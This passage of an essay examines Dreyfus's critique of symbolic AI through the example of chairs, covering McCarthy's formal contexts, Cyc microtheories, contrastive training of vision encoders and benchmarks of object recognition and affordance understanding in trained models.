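Dreyfus (1998) was still making this point after default reasoning had become standard. His lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, given at the University of Houston, uses a children's story about Jack's birthday. Janet wants to buy Jack a kite, but Penny tells her that he already has one and "will make you take it back". To work out that "it" is the new kite, a program needs the fact that people do not want two of the same thing. This is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies, though somebody may have too many marbles. It is also unclear where to store the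 fact, since it doesn't belong especially to birthdays, gifts or household objects.

A default logic can easily represent exceptions to exceptions, so the story doesn't count against the logic itself. But the programmer still has to supply each layer, and the program has to determine when marbles are relevant. Defaults also make the search harder in one way, because to conclude that a chair is normal, a program must establish that none of its facts makes the chair abnormal, which may involve checking all of them. In a logic as expressive as the one McCarthy wanted, no procedure can always complete this check, so practical programs have to use simpler logics or accept a guess.

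One could try to write rules that state which facts are relevant. Dreyfus (1998), in *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98*, gave the example of a horse race, where a jockey's past results are normally relevant but the goldenrod growing beside the track is not, unless the jockey is allergic to it. According to the class notes, Lenat tried to write such rules explicitly and failed after more than a thousand. This shows how laborious the approach is. Dreyfus's argument that it can never work repeats the regress of rules and has the same weaknesses.

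### Statements that are true in a context

McCarthy also came to think that defaults were not enough. In *Reifying Context* (1989), he gives a rule for crossing water by boat. Its stated conditions are fairly trivial, such as that the person is in the boat and the water is navigable, and a single clause about abnormality covers everything else that might go wrong. He thought that spelling out this clause might be possible but would not be easy. He proposed instead to treat the rule as true only in a certain context, and to let the program refer to that context by name.

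In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Dreyfus had challenged optimists about AI to show how the human context "can either be ignored or programmed". McCarthy tried something in between, giving each context a name and stating some facts about it while leaving the rest open. He distinguished contexts from the situations of his earlier work. "The chair is in the garden" may be true in a situation, but which chair and which garden the speaker means depends on the context. McCarthy's contexts are closer than his situations to what Dreyfus had meant by a situation.

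McCarthy first proposed formal contexts in print in 1987. In 1993 McCarthy, in *Notes on Formalizing Context*, adopted the notation ist(*c*, *p*), which means that the proposition *p* is true in the context *c*. Thus both of these can hold:

ist(Sherlock Holmes stories, "Holmes is a detective")
ist(US legal history, "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice")

A second expression, value(*c*, *t*), stands for what a term *t* refers to in *c*. For example, the number of Holmes's wives is 0 in the stories and 1 in legal history. His mother's maiden name is Jackson in legal history, and would still be Jackson if nobody today knew it. In the stories, she has no maiden name.

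If a program knows ist(*c*, *p*), it can *enter* the context *c* and write just *p*. It can then reason as though *c* were the whole world, infer another statement *q*, and *leave*, recording ist(*c*, *q*). This resembles the common technique in logic of making an assumption, drawing a conclusion and then stating that the conclusion follows from the assumption. But contexts can support inferences that conditionals cannot. Suppose that "I am in the office" is true in a context associated with five o'clock and false in one associated with six. A program can infer that I left in between. If the two statements were only the conditionals "if it is five, I am in the office" and "if it is six, I am not", it could infer little more than that it is not both five and six.

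McCarthy calls the rules that carry statements from one context to another lifting rules. His main example is a small theory that leaves out time, in which whatever is on a thing is also above it. Suppose a program that keeps track of time knows that a cushion is on a chair at noon. A lifting rule turns this into "the cushion is on the chair" in a context for noon. A second rule makes the small theory true in every such context. The program enters the noon context, infers that the cushion is above the chair, then leaves the context and concludes that the cushion is above the chair at noon. The programmer can therefore write the theory once, in its simplest form, and use it in programs with very different purposes. McCarthy and Buvac (1997), in *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)*, note that inner contexts are often specialised in time, place and terminology.

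### A chair in the props store and the saleroom

A theatre is selling off its stores, which include a balsa-wood chair, item 17, that one actor breaks over another's head. The props department calls anything a chair if it looks like one from the stalls, while the saleroom calls it a chair only if an adult can sit on it. So the following are both true:

ist(props, chair(item 17))
ist(sale, ¬chair(item 17))

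Without the contexts, these would be a contradiction, from which every other statement follows in ordinary logic. Now suppose that a program has to turn the props list into a sale catalogue. It works in an outer context with four rules:

1. If something is a chair in the props context, it looks like a chair.
2. If something is breakaway in the props context, it will not bear an adult.
3. If something looks like a chair, it will bear an adult, unless it is abnormal.
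4. In the sale context, a thing is a chair if it looks like one and will bear an adult, and is not a chair if it will not bear an adult.

Item 18 is an ordinary kitchen chair from the same store.

| Step | Item 17 | Item 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Props list | Chair, breakaway | Chair |
| Leave the props context and apply rule 1 | Looks like a chair | Looks like a chair |
| Apply rules 2 and 3 | Will not bear an adult | Will bear an adult, by default |
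| Apply rule 4 | ist(sale, ¬chair(item 17)) | ist(sale, chair(item 18)) |

If someone later finds that woodworm has weakened item 18, the program can withdraw the last two entries in that item's column. McCarthy had in mind a commercial use of this kind, in which the US Air Force and General Electric might each have a database of jet engine prices based on different assumptions about spare parts and warranties. A program that compares the prices needs a wider context in which it can state what each one includes.

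The example shows that a machine can use the statement "this is a chair" even when the statement depends on context. But the four rules supply most of the knowledge needed, and only someone who knew both trades could have written them. The rules also don't help a program find out whether it is in a saleroom or a theatre.

### Cyc's microtheories

R. V. Guha, who developed the idea alongside McCarthy in his 1991 Stanford thesis, built contexts into Cyc. Most of Cyc's contexts are microtheories, groups of statements that share the same assumptions. A microtheory inherits statements from more general ones, so the staff do not have to repeat in every theory about furniture that solid objects fall. Two microtheories may also contradict each other. For example, one about *Dracula* can include vampires, though a more general one contains the statement that there are none. In 1998 Lenat suggested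 locating each context along twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture and topic.

This arrangement also narrows the search for relevant facts. A program that answers a question in the microtheory for theatre props can ignore Cyc's facts about chemistry. But whoever asks the question normally chooses the microtheory, and so decides much of what counts as relevant. McCarthy, in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, complains about research that leaves people to do parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do itself, and choosing the context is one of these parts. In *Concepts of Logical AI* (2000), he accepts that there is often no limit in advance on which facts may be relevant to a common-sense problem. He thought Cyc was useful but needed further progress in logic.

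### Contexts that nobody can describe completely

McCarthy wrote in 1993 that some microtheories are "poor" and we can describe them completely, but that other contexts are "rich objects". His example is the context of a conversation, where "we cannot list all the common assumptions of the participants". In 1986 he had already called it a key idea that a context is never assumed to be fully known, and in 1989 he wrote that a person or machine may know facts about a context without knowing the context.

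Here McCarthy agrees, at least about conversations, with Dreyfus, who had written in 1972 that there is no reason to think people could ever make their situation completely explicit, even if they tried. Dreyfus took this as a reason to doubt that machines could deal with situations at all, but that doesn't follow. A program might store the facts that "the chair" means Professor Lee in this morning's meeting and that the meeting is about budgets. It can use both facts to work out who should receive a complaint, without a list of everything else that the people in the room take for granted. People reason the same way about a friend's family, which they couldn't describe completely either.

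A defender of Dreyfus could ask what the unlisted part of a context does inside the machine. The name "this morning's meeting" suggests a great deal about meetings to a person who reads the formula, but it gives the program nothing beyond the statements in which it occurs. If the program has no statement that people at meetings dislike being interrupted, calling the context rich does not supply one. Calling it rich does stop the program from treating its list of facts as complete, so the program will not conclude that something is false merely because nobody has entered it, and it can look for more information or ask. McCarthy's proposal therefore shows that a program can reason about a context without a full listing of it. It does not explain where the missing facts come from when the program needs them, or address the view that some of what is missing is know-how, which no further statement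 would supply.

McCarthy's formalism deals better with the antinomy in Dreyfus's regress of contexts, which is that there must always be a broader context but also an ultimate one. McCarthy denied that there is a most general context. At any moment, however, a program has an outermost context, whose assumptions it uses without stating them. It can leave that context by replacing each belief *p* with ist(*c*₀, *p*), where *c*₀ is the context it has just left, and it can repeat this indefinitely. He calls this regress infinite but harmless, because the program takes a step only when there is a reason to and does not need the wider context in order to use the narrower one. So there can always be a broader context, even though the program always relies on a current outermost one.

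McCarthy's example is gravity. Words such as "on" and "above" presuppose it, as does almost everything people know about chairs. To reason about a seat in a space station, a program would have to leave the context in which things fall, and drop the assumption of gravity. McCarthy observes that people could do this long before anyone went into space, though not easily. Jules Verne, for example, mistakenly thought that travellers to the moon would feel the earth's pull until a certain point, and then the moon's. McCarthy wrote in 1993 that nobody had tried to give programs this ability, and that when and how a program should leave its outermost context was "entirely an open subject". The logic can represent the wider context once something has prompted the program to move there, but noticing that the old assumptions have failed is a separate ability, which Dreyfus thought depended on being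 in the situation.

### McCarthy's replies to Dreyfus

Dreyfus presented the 1992 edition of his book as a view of a period that had already ended. In 1996 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published five reviews of it with a response by Dreyfus. In one of the reviews, McCarthy disputed the claim that symbolic AI had become a degenerating research programme and defended the progress of its logical branch.

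McCarthy had set out his general answer ten years earlier in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986), a response to an essay by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. He admits that the problem of common-sense knowledge was still unsolved, but says that this does not prove it unsolvable. Researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s, and formal default reasoning did not appear until the late 1970s. In the longer essay of the same month, he adds that the critics had not commented on default logics and that their supposed proofs were "merely appeals to intuition". He was right that slow progress does not prove impossibility, but his own intuition that more logic would solve the remaining problems was no better supported than theirs. How a program chooses its premises was almost as open a question in 1986 as when Bar-Hillel had raised it.

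The Dreyfus brothers had also proposed an alternative, that a child who plays with solids and liquids for years may simply collect typical cases and learn a skilled response to each. They suggested that there might be no theory of everyday physics simpler than a list of these cases, and that even the list would be useless without an ability to recognise similarities. McCarthy did not rule out that AI would need processes other than logical inference, but he complained that the brothers had not described this ability. He argued that it could not consist only of comparing whole images, because it has to match parts as well. For example, someone who has seen only wooden chairs has to recognise which part of a moulded plastic one corresponds to the seat.

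## How trained vision and language models handle chairs

McCarthy had wanted the Dreyfus brothers to describe the ability to recognise similarities, and trained models now have an artificial version of it. Engineers set up a neural network, a long chain of calculations with adjustable numerical weights. A training program then changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a large collection of examples, without anyone supplying a definition of a chair. Engineers can write down every step of the resulting calculation, even if they cannot explain what each number in it stands for.

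### From a photograph to the words "a chair"

A common way to label a picture uses two networks. The first, an image encoder, turns the picture into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe one of the best, which they built mainly at Meta. Its largest version takes pictures of 448 by 448 pixels, each with three colour values, for a total of 602,112 numbers. The encoder cuts the picture into 1,024 small squares and gives each its own vector. Fifty layers of calculation then revise these vectors, and in each layer the numbers for one square depend partly on those for the others. A strip of brown wood can therefore end up with different numbers in a picture of a chair than in a picture of a fence. Finally, the encoder condenses the whole picture into a single vector of 1,280 numbers.

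The second network, a text encoder, turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries as the image's vector, so a program can compare the two directly. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Before training the weights are random, and the comparison is worthless. The training program improves it with pairs of pictures and captions from the web. Bolya and colleagues used 5.4 billion pairs and went through them about sixteen times. The method, contrastive training, became well known through CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021. The program takes a batch of *n* pairs and computes the similarity *s*ᵢⱼ between every picture *i* and every caption *j*. It turns the similarities for picture *i* into probabilities:

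*p*ᵢⱼ = exp(*k* *s*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*k* *s*ᵢ₁) + … + exp(*k* *s*ᵢₙ)]

Here *k* is a scale factor that makes small differences in similarity count for more. The probability *p*ᵢᵢ is the share that picture *i* gives to its own caption. The program also does the calculation the other way round, and *q*ᵢᵢ is the share that caption *i* gives to its own picture. Training lowers the quantity

*L* = −(1/2*n*) × [(log *p*₁₁ + log *q*₁₁) + … + (log *p*ₙₙ + log *q*ₙₙ)],

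which would be zero if every picture and caption gave its whole share to its partner.

Suppose a batch has only three pairs and *k* is 10. The similarities in the table are invented, and an arrow marks each one that training changes.

| | "a chair in a kitchen" | "a horse in a field" | "a table set for dinner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a chair | 0.3 → 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| Photo of a horse | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
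| Photo of a table | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Before training, the program assigns the photo of the chair a 71 per cent probability of matching the caption about the table and only 26 per cent of matching its own. The mistake is understandable if the chair is standing at a table. During training, the program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect *L*, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers *L*, and repeats this for batch after batch. Afterwards, the probability for the photo's own caption is 98 per cent, and *L* has fallen from 0.43 to 0.03.

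The method treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, even if it fits the picture. Bolya and colleagues used batches of about 131,000 pairs, many of which must have contained chairs. *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a variant called SigLIP, which scores each picture-caption pair separately instead of giving each caption a share of a fixed total.

A program labels a new picture by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors for a list of names. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes the procedure for a thousand names, but three are enough to illustrate it. If the similarities are 0.24 for "a chair", 0.21 for "a stool" and 0.20 for "a bench", and *k* is 100, "a chair" gets 94 per cent. The percentages depend on which names are on the list. If the only names were "a chair" and "a horse", the program would probably label an upturned rubbish bin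 as a chair. Adding "a rubbish bin" to the list could correct this, much as adding a frame could in Minsky's system.

The same work also tests encoders without text. For each new picture, the program finds the ten most similar pictures in a labelled collection and takes the most common label among them. This is close to how the Dreyfus brothers thought a child might learn about solids and liquids.

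Trained encoders can also become sensitive to the parts of things without being given labels for them. Zhang and colleagues built an encoder whose layers contain 32 small sub-networks, only some of which process any given square of the picture. In one layer, one sub-network mainly processed the squares showing a dog's ears, and another those showing its eyes and nose.

An encoder can match a picture with a name, but it can't answer a question such as "Could a toddler sit on this?", so engineers join it to a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Zhang and colleagues first trained only a small connecting network, which converts the picture's vectors into a form the language model can take in alongside words. They then trained all the parts together and finished by training on examples of the tasks they wanted the model to do. The resulting multimodal model takes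 in both pictures and text and answers in words.

### Overturned chairs and odd rooms

Photographs on the web mostly show chairs upright, from the front or side, in rooms where one would expect them. A model could score well on such pictures and still fail in a real house. In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues tested this using photographs with randomised backgrounds, object rotations and viewpoints. According to MIT CSAIL's *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world's best vision models*, paid freelancers took the pictures, which show objects tipped on their sides in cluttered rooms. Leading models had scored 97 per cent on ImageNet, the standard collection at the time, but scored 50 to 55 per cent on these pictures.

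Some of the drop came from clutter. Models of the time gave one label to a whole photograph, even if it showed a chair, a lamp and a pile of washing. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) applied models to the object alone and found a smaller but still large drop.

Most of that gap has since closed. Perception Encoder, with no special training on ObjectNet, labelled 88.2 per cent of the photographs correctly when choosing among the 113 kinds of object that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and 79.0 per cent when choosing among all 313. The 88.2 per cent was still the highest score in the comparison that Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026, where their own largest encoder reached 87.0 per cent.

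The models improved without a body or a written account of how people use furniture. Bolya and colleagues gained 2.4 points on ObjectNet by heavily cropping the training pictures, varying their brightness and colour, and flipping some left to right. Further training on 22 million captioned videos raised the largest encoder's score from 87.1 to 88.2. Most of the 2019 models' errors therefore came from ordinary visual difficulty, which more varied examples could reduce.

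ObjectNet tests only whether a model can pick out an object. Its overall scores do not show how many of the chairs a model got right, and Bolya and colleagues compare encoders only with one another, not with people. Some of the remaining errors probably come from confusing similar names, since the score falls by nine points when the list of names is longer. The same encoder did less well on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from rich and poor homes around the world, labelling only 62.3 per cent of them correctly. That may be because household things look different in poor homes, although a picture of a room can also have more than one reasonable label.

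### Objects without their usual surroundings

Surroundings help people to recognise things at a glance. In 2004 the psychologists Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter showed people photographs for 80 milliseconds each, and people named the main object more accurately when it belonged in the scene. Vision models use surroundings too. In 2020 Kai Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Models could often guess the type of object from the background alone. With the most misleading backgrounds, they mislabelled up to 87.5 per cent of pictures whose objects they could otherwise recognise. But the more accurate models relied less on the background.

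*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested recognition without surroundings. Each picture showed one of 51 computer-modelled everyday objects on an empty background, either upright or turned to an odd angle. There were two names to choose from for each picture, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| | Upright | Unusual pose |
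|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision-only networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With no time limit, people took about two seconds and hardly ever made a mistake, even though the pictures showed no room, table or people around the object. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that later ones have replaced, did almost as well. Neither people nor the best model needed the surroundings to choose between two names for a familiar object. But the two names were a strong hint, which made the test easier.

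The weaker models' mistakes were visual. All five vision-only networks labelled a tilted stretcher a matchstick, presumably because its thin legs look like matches, while most people who saw it for only 40 milliseconds got it right. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on details where people relied on the overall structure. They chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network had failed on them, which may put networks at a disadvantage. On the rest, people were still nearly perfect, and the best of the five networks scored 82 per cent.

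Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, kept the surroundings but made them misleading. They asked multimodal models whether a certain object was present in each of fifty photographs from an existing test. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions. In the original questions, the objects that were present suited the scene and those that were absent were plainly out of place. Li and colleagues then asked about a different object in each photograph, one whose presence or absence was unexpected. For a picture of a baseball field, for instance, they replaced a question about a bat with one about a vehicle, which was there but which few people would expect. GPT-5 answered all fifty original questions correctly but only about thirty of the new ones, where guessing would give twenty-five.

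They then generated two thousand such questions about a thousand photographs. GPT-5 got 79 per cent right. It was right about 71 per cent of the objects that were present and 89 per cent of those that were absent. There is no proper human score, but Li and colleagues checked three hundred questions by hand and found problems with only 2 per cent, so a careful viewer could presumably answer nearly all of them.

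These errors come from relying too much on context. Suppose that nine out of ten photographs of dining rooms contain a chair. One photograph shows a blurred shape by the window, and such shapes appear three times as often in photographs without a chair as in photographs with one. The odds on a chair are 9 to 1 multiplied by 1 to 3, or 3 to 1. A model that answers "yes" will usually be right, but it will also report chairs in a dining room whose chairs are away for repair. Li and colleagues describe the failures in much the same way, saying that what the model has learned about such scenes determines the answer when the evidence from the object is weak.

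They also write that visual difficulty cannot explain the fall in scores on the first fifty photographs, since the images are the same. This goes too far, because they changed the object in question, and a vehicle beyond a baseball field may be small and partly hidden. Their own figures suggest that both causes matter. GPT-5 found 94 per cent of large objects in an ordinary test and 84 per cent in theirs. For small objects, the figures were 78 and 68 per cent. Training can also reduce the weakness somewhat. After practice on just six hundred similar questions, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 80 to 83 per cent on the full test.

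### Which way the chair faces

A person needs to know where the front of a chair is to sit down, but a model can name the chair correctly without this information. *V-CAPE* (2026) reports an October 2026 test of how well encoders could identify the side from which a product was pictured. On one set of pictures, encoders trained with captions were right 33 to 47 per cent of the time and were strongly biased towards "front view". Encoders trained on pictures without text were right 56.8 per cent of the time.

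Contrastive training does little to teach encoders which way an object faces. People who put a photograph of a chair on a web page seldom write that it faces left. Bolya and colleagues' practice of flipping pictures makes this worse, because training then matches a chair that faces left and its mirror image to the same caption. But models can learn direction if they are trained for it. Networks built to estimate orientation scored 91.1 per cent on another of *V-CAPE*'s sets, though only about 59 per cent on the harder one. So the weakness comes from the training examples. It falls somewhere between picking out a chair and understanding one, because knowing which side is the front is part of knowing how to use a chair but doesn't require knowing why anyone would want to sit.

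*Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) tested people and models on a related task, judging whether objects fit together in space. When the object was a chair, people were right 86.8 per cent of the time and Llama 3.2 11B, a small model from 2024, 28.8 per cent. Guessing would give about 8 per cent. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two cheaper models from 2025, scored below 22 per cent on pictures grouped by distance and by lighting. Larger and newer models might do much better. A model that scores poorly might also still name the chair correctly, since the test measures geometry rather than naming.

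### Who can sit on what

Questions about an object's use come closer to testing whether a model understands it. GRUFF and the program of Grabner and colleagues looked for places to sit using rules their makers had written about what sitting requires. In *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked multimodal models about affordances without giving them such rules. Their test, A4Bench, has two thousand questions about pictures, and several kinds bear directly on seats. One kind concerns differences between individuals. For example, a pushchair is a seat for an infant but not for an adult, and whether someone can sit on a ledge depends on the length of their legs. Another kind concerns culture and includes Gibson's example of the mailbox. These two kinds roughly match the first and third of Dreyfus's layers, inborn structure and cultural skill.

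| Questions | Best human score | Best model score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.3% | 18.1% (Gemini 2.0 Pro) | 5.6% |
| Everyday settings | 83.6% | 20.0% (GPT-4o) | 1.3% |
| Differences between cultures | 84.8% | 24.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.9% |
| Differences between individuals | 81.7% | 12.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.05% |

The gap is very large, but the method exaggerates it. Annotators and models took turns revising each question until a model answered it incorrectly, so the questions were designed to be hard for models but did not have to be hard for people. The scoring is also strict. A question may have several right answers, and a model gets credit only if it picks all of them and no wrong ones, without being told how many there are.

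Scoring each option separately removes the second problem. By that measure, Gemini 2.0 Pro misjudged 40 per cent of the options, compared with 7 per cent for the best human result and 48 per cent for random guessing. The model still did poorly, mostly because it left out correct answers. Some of these omissions may be due to the wording of the options. One sample question shows what is evidently a compass and asks which descriptions fit its affordance. One option is that it is a small device that operates by the earth's magnetic field. This is true, but it describes how a compass works rather than what anyone can do with it.

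All seventeen models in the test date from April 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released several stronger generations, so the scores don't measure what models can do at the end of 2026. The scores also don't show why the models failed. Wang and colleagues replaced the names of objects with "this object" and chose some pictures to mislead, such as one of a pillow that looks like a fire hydrant. A wrong answer about a ledge could come from a lack of knowledge about how leg length affects sitting, or from a wrong estimate of the ledge's height. To separate these causes, one could tell the model in words that the ledge is 90 centimetres high and the sitter is a toddler, and see whether it still makes the mistake.

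*Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) tests more directly what models know about bodies, in a small experiment with *point-light figures*, which show a person only as a few dots at the joints. People can recognise an upright figure from its outstretched limbs in a single still image. One version of Gemini 2.0 identified the dots as a constellation, while two others did much better at seeing a body. But when the researchers tilted the picture by 20 degrees, the performance of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro broke down. These models may have learned what such figures usually look like without learning how the parts of a body fit together. The unusual style of picture could also explain the failure, so a model that fails on tilted dots may have no trouble with a photograph of someone slumped in an armchair.

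### Improvised uses in words alone

Researchers can also test knowledge of how objects are used without pictures, which rules out visual difficulty as a cause of errors. In 2000 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson wrote short stories about people who have to improvise. In one, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with leaves. In another version, she fills it with water. People found the leaves sensible and the water absurd. Neither is a usual filling for a sweater, so readers can't rely on having seen the phrase before. Glenberg and Robertson argued that readers work out whether the filled sweater would work as a pillow under someone's head.

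They compared people's ratings with latent semantic analysis, a computer method that represents a word by the passages it occurs in. Its similarity scores did not distinguish the workable solutions from the unworkable ones. A similar example is easy to invent for chairs. A hiker with tired legs could sit on an upturned bucket but not on an upturned umbrella, although "bucket" and "umbrella" both rarely occur with "sit".

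Cameron Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with newer language models. Only GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to the workable solutions, and its probabilities accounted for about a third of the effect on people's ratings. This was a change from 2000, because GPT-3 had learned from text alone. The remaining two thirds could reflect knowledge that people get from their bodies, but could equally reflect the limits of a 2020 model, so they don't show what present models lack.

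Later tests require the solver to find a solution, not only to judge one. MacGyver, a set of more than 1,600 problems published in 2024, describes everyday difficulties that people can solve only by using ordinary objects in unusual ways. Both people and language models found the problems hard. People did well with familiar kinds of problem but struggled where they lacked specialist knowledge. The models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible steps. Since the problems were in words, these errors show a failure of understanding rather than of vision. Researchers are still writing harder tests of this ability. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) cites one from the same year, CreativityBench, which tests whether AI agents can find new uses for tools from the actions the tools make possible.

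### Robots and unfamiliar furniture

Robots provide a more demanding test, because their mistakes have consequences that a wrong label does not. In a standard task for simulated robots, the program starts somewhere in a computer model of a real home it has never been in and has to find an object such as a chair, a bed or a toilet. In 2023 Ram Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a program first to imitate people doing this task and then by trial and error. It succeeded 65 per cent of the time, five percentage points more than any previous program. The task requires recognising a chair and having some sense of where in a home chairs are likely to be, but not knowing how to sit on one.

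Robots that handle objects are sensitive to the angle from which they see them. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) describes simulations in which researchers moved a camera round a robot in steps of five degrees. They trained the controlling model on views 15 degrees apart and tested it on the views in between. GR00T N1.7, a model that turns pictures and instructions into movements, succeeded in 28.4 per cent of attempts from the unfamiliar angles, and the researchers' improved version succeeded in 38.4 per cent. The six tasks did not involve furniture, but the result suggests that ordinary visual difficulties still matter a good deal when a model has to act on what it sees, even if encoders now name objects from odd angles quite well.

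The most direct test with chairs used a simulated sitter rather than a large trained model. Hongtao Wu, Gregory Chirikjian and others had already used the sitter to recognise chairs, and then built it into a robot that had to seat a teddy bear. In *Put the Bear on the Chair!* (2022), they report that the robot scanned a chair, dropped the simulated body onto a virtual copy of it, and used the body's final posture to plan where to put the bear. They adjusted the system on three chairs and tested it on twelve new ones, where it nearly always succeeded. If a chair faced the wrong way for the robot to reach the seat, the robot gave a person spoken or written directions for turning it round.

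## What trained models show about Minsky's and Dreyfus's positions

Minsky had expected people to give a machine at least the first part of its common sense as explicit knowledge. Dreyfus had expected that a machine without human needs and a human body would not learn to group things as people do. Trained models fit neither expectation, and one can read their success in at least four ways:

- Dreyfus was right, because progress came when researchers stopped writing facts down.
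- Minsky was right, because a machine without a body acquired enough knowledge from records of human life.
- Both were wrong, because computation can capture context, but not as a list of facts.
- The dispute is untouched, because the models pick out chairs without understanding them.

### What Dreyfus expected of neural networks

Research on neural networks is about as old as symbolic AI. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt trained a simple network, the perceptron, to tell patterns apart. He thought it was easier to build a system that learns and then study it than to specify intelligent behaviour in advance. Minsky and Papert replied in *Perceptrons* (1969), which proves that a network with a single layer of adjustable weights has severe limits.

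Suppose a machine should respond only when exactly one of two lamps is on. It gives each lamp a weight, adds up the weights of the lit lamps, and responds if the total exceeds a threshold. Since one lamp is enough, each weight must exceed the threshold. The threshold can't be negative, or the machine would respond with both lamps off. But then the two weights together also exceed the threshold, so the machine wrongly responds when both lamps are on. Adding a middle layer solves this. One unit detects whether at least one lamp is on, another detects whether both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first.

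Minsky and Papert's theorems applied only to single-layer perceptrons, but they added an "intuitive judgment" that adding layers would be sterile. That judgment was wrong, since the best present encoders have dozens of layers. By 1970 hardly anyone was working on neural networks. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988) attributed this partly to a philosophical prejudice against holism, a view Minsky and Papert had openly set out to combat.

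By 1988 neural networks were back in fashion. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart welcomed them but doubted that they would get far, because examples alone don't determine how a network should treat a new case. A designer can build a network so that it can make only generalisations that are sensible in one context, but it then has the designer's common sense for that context only. The brothers concluded that a network that is to learn humanlike associations from its own experience must share "our needs, desires, and emotions" and have a humanlike body that can move and be injured as ours can.

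Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) repeated the point in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, writing that a network must share the human brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialisation if it is to generalise as people do. They added that two networks can agree on every training example and still give completely different answers to new cases. Both this article and the 1992 edition of Dreyfus's book include a story, which the article calls a legend, about an army network that had learned to spot tanks among trees. It failed on new photographs because all the original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one. In the book, Dreyfus wrote that networks were probably just getting their "deserved chance to fail".

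In 2007 Dreyfus was more hopeful about one model of the brain, which the neuroscientist Walter Freeman had based on how rabbits learn smells. But he thought a computer version would acquire a human sense of what matters only if programmers added a detailed model of a body like ours, with its pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background, and he saw no chance of that happening.

### How the prediction turned out

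The prediction has failed as a claim about sorting chairs and other everyday objects. The best encoders name nearly nine in ten of ObjectNet's oddly placed objects, and no encoder gets tired or can be hurt. But the 1988 prediction applied only to a network that learns from its own experience, as opposed to one whose trainer specifies the associations. Encoders fall between the two. No trainer decided that a certain beanbag belongs with a certain armchair, but many people had photographed such things and written captions for them, and those people had the needs and bodies that the brothers thought necessary. A network can evidently learn much of people's sense of similarity from their photographs and captions, without having the needs that produced it.

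In 1992 Dreyfus wrote that people see mirror images as similar because of their bodies, and that we would call a system stupid if it consistently put them in different classes. Bolya and colleagues dealt with this by flipping some of the training pictures from left to right. A few lines of code replaced what Dreyfus had attributed to the body, although the engineers who wrote them already knew that a chair is still a chair in a mirror. The substitute is also cruder, because people who treat the two images as the same kind of thing still notice which way the chair faces, while encoders often don't distinguish the two directions.

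The warning that networks would disagree about new cases was half right. The five vision networks all gave a tilted stretcher the same label, "matchstick", but people would not. The tank problem is also real, since models use backgrounds as clues, though more accurate models rely on them less.

Dreyfus also doubted on practical grounds that a machine could learn which features matter by keeping statistics, because a feature may matter only in combination with others. With 300 features there are 44,850 pairs, about 4.5 million groups of three, and some 10⁹⁰ combinations in all. He thought the brain could gather statistics on a scale "far beyond current or foreseeable computers". Computers have grown far more than he foresaw, and his argument applies only to a program that keeps a separate tally for each combination. A deep network uses the same fixed set of weights for all combinations, so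 what it learns from one also changes its response to many others.

### Progress without written facts

Dreyfus's defenders have good reason to call the success of networks a victory, because he and his brother said in advance what it would mean. In 1988 they wrote that if networks with several layers fulfilled their promise, researchers would have to give up the old conviction that intelligent behaviour requires a formal theory of the world in the mind. Engineers built the encoders without writing such a theory, which Cyc's staff had spent forty years on, and the encoders recognise chairs that no hand-written program could.

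But Dreyfus expected networks to fail too. His claim that people need not write the facts down has held up, but networks have succeeded without what he thought a learner must share with people. Rosenblatt, who thought learning would succeed where specification was hard, has a better claim to have been right.

The success of one method also doesn't prove that another could never have worked. Minsky and Papert asked only that the equivalent of what people know be present in some effective form, and a trained model might satisfy that requirement. Much of the text that language models learn from consists of facts that people wrote down in encyclopedias, manuals and furniture catalogues, though nobody selected those facts for a machine or put them into separate entries.

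### Knowledge without a body

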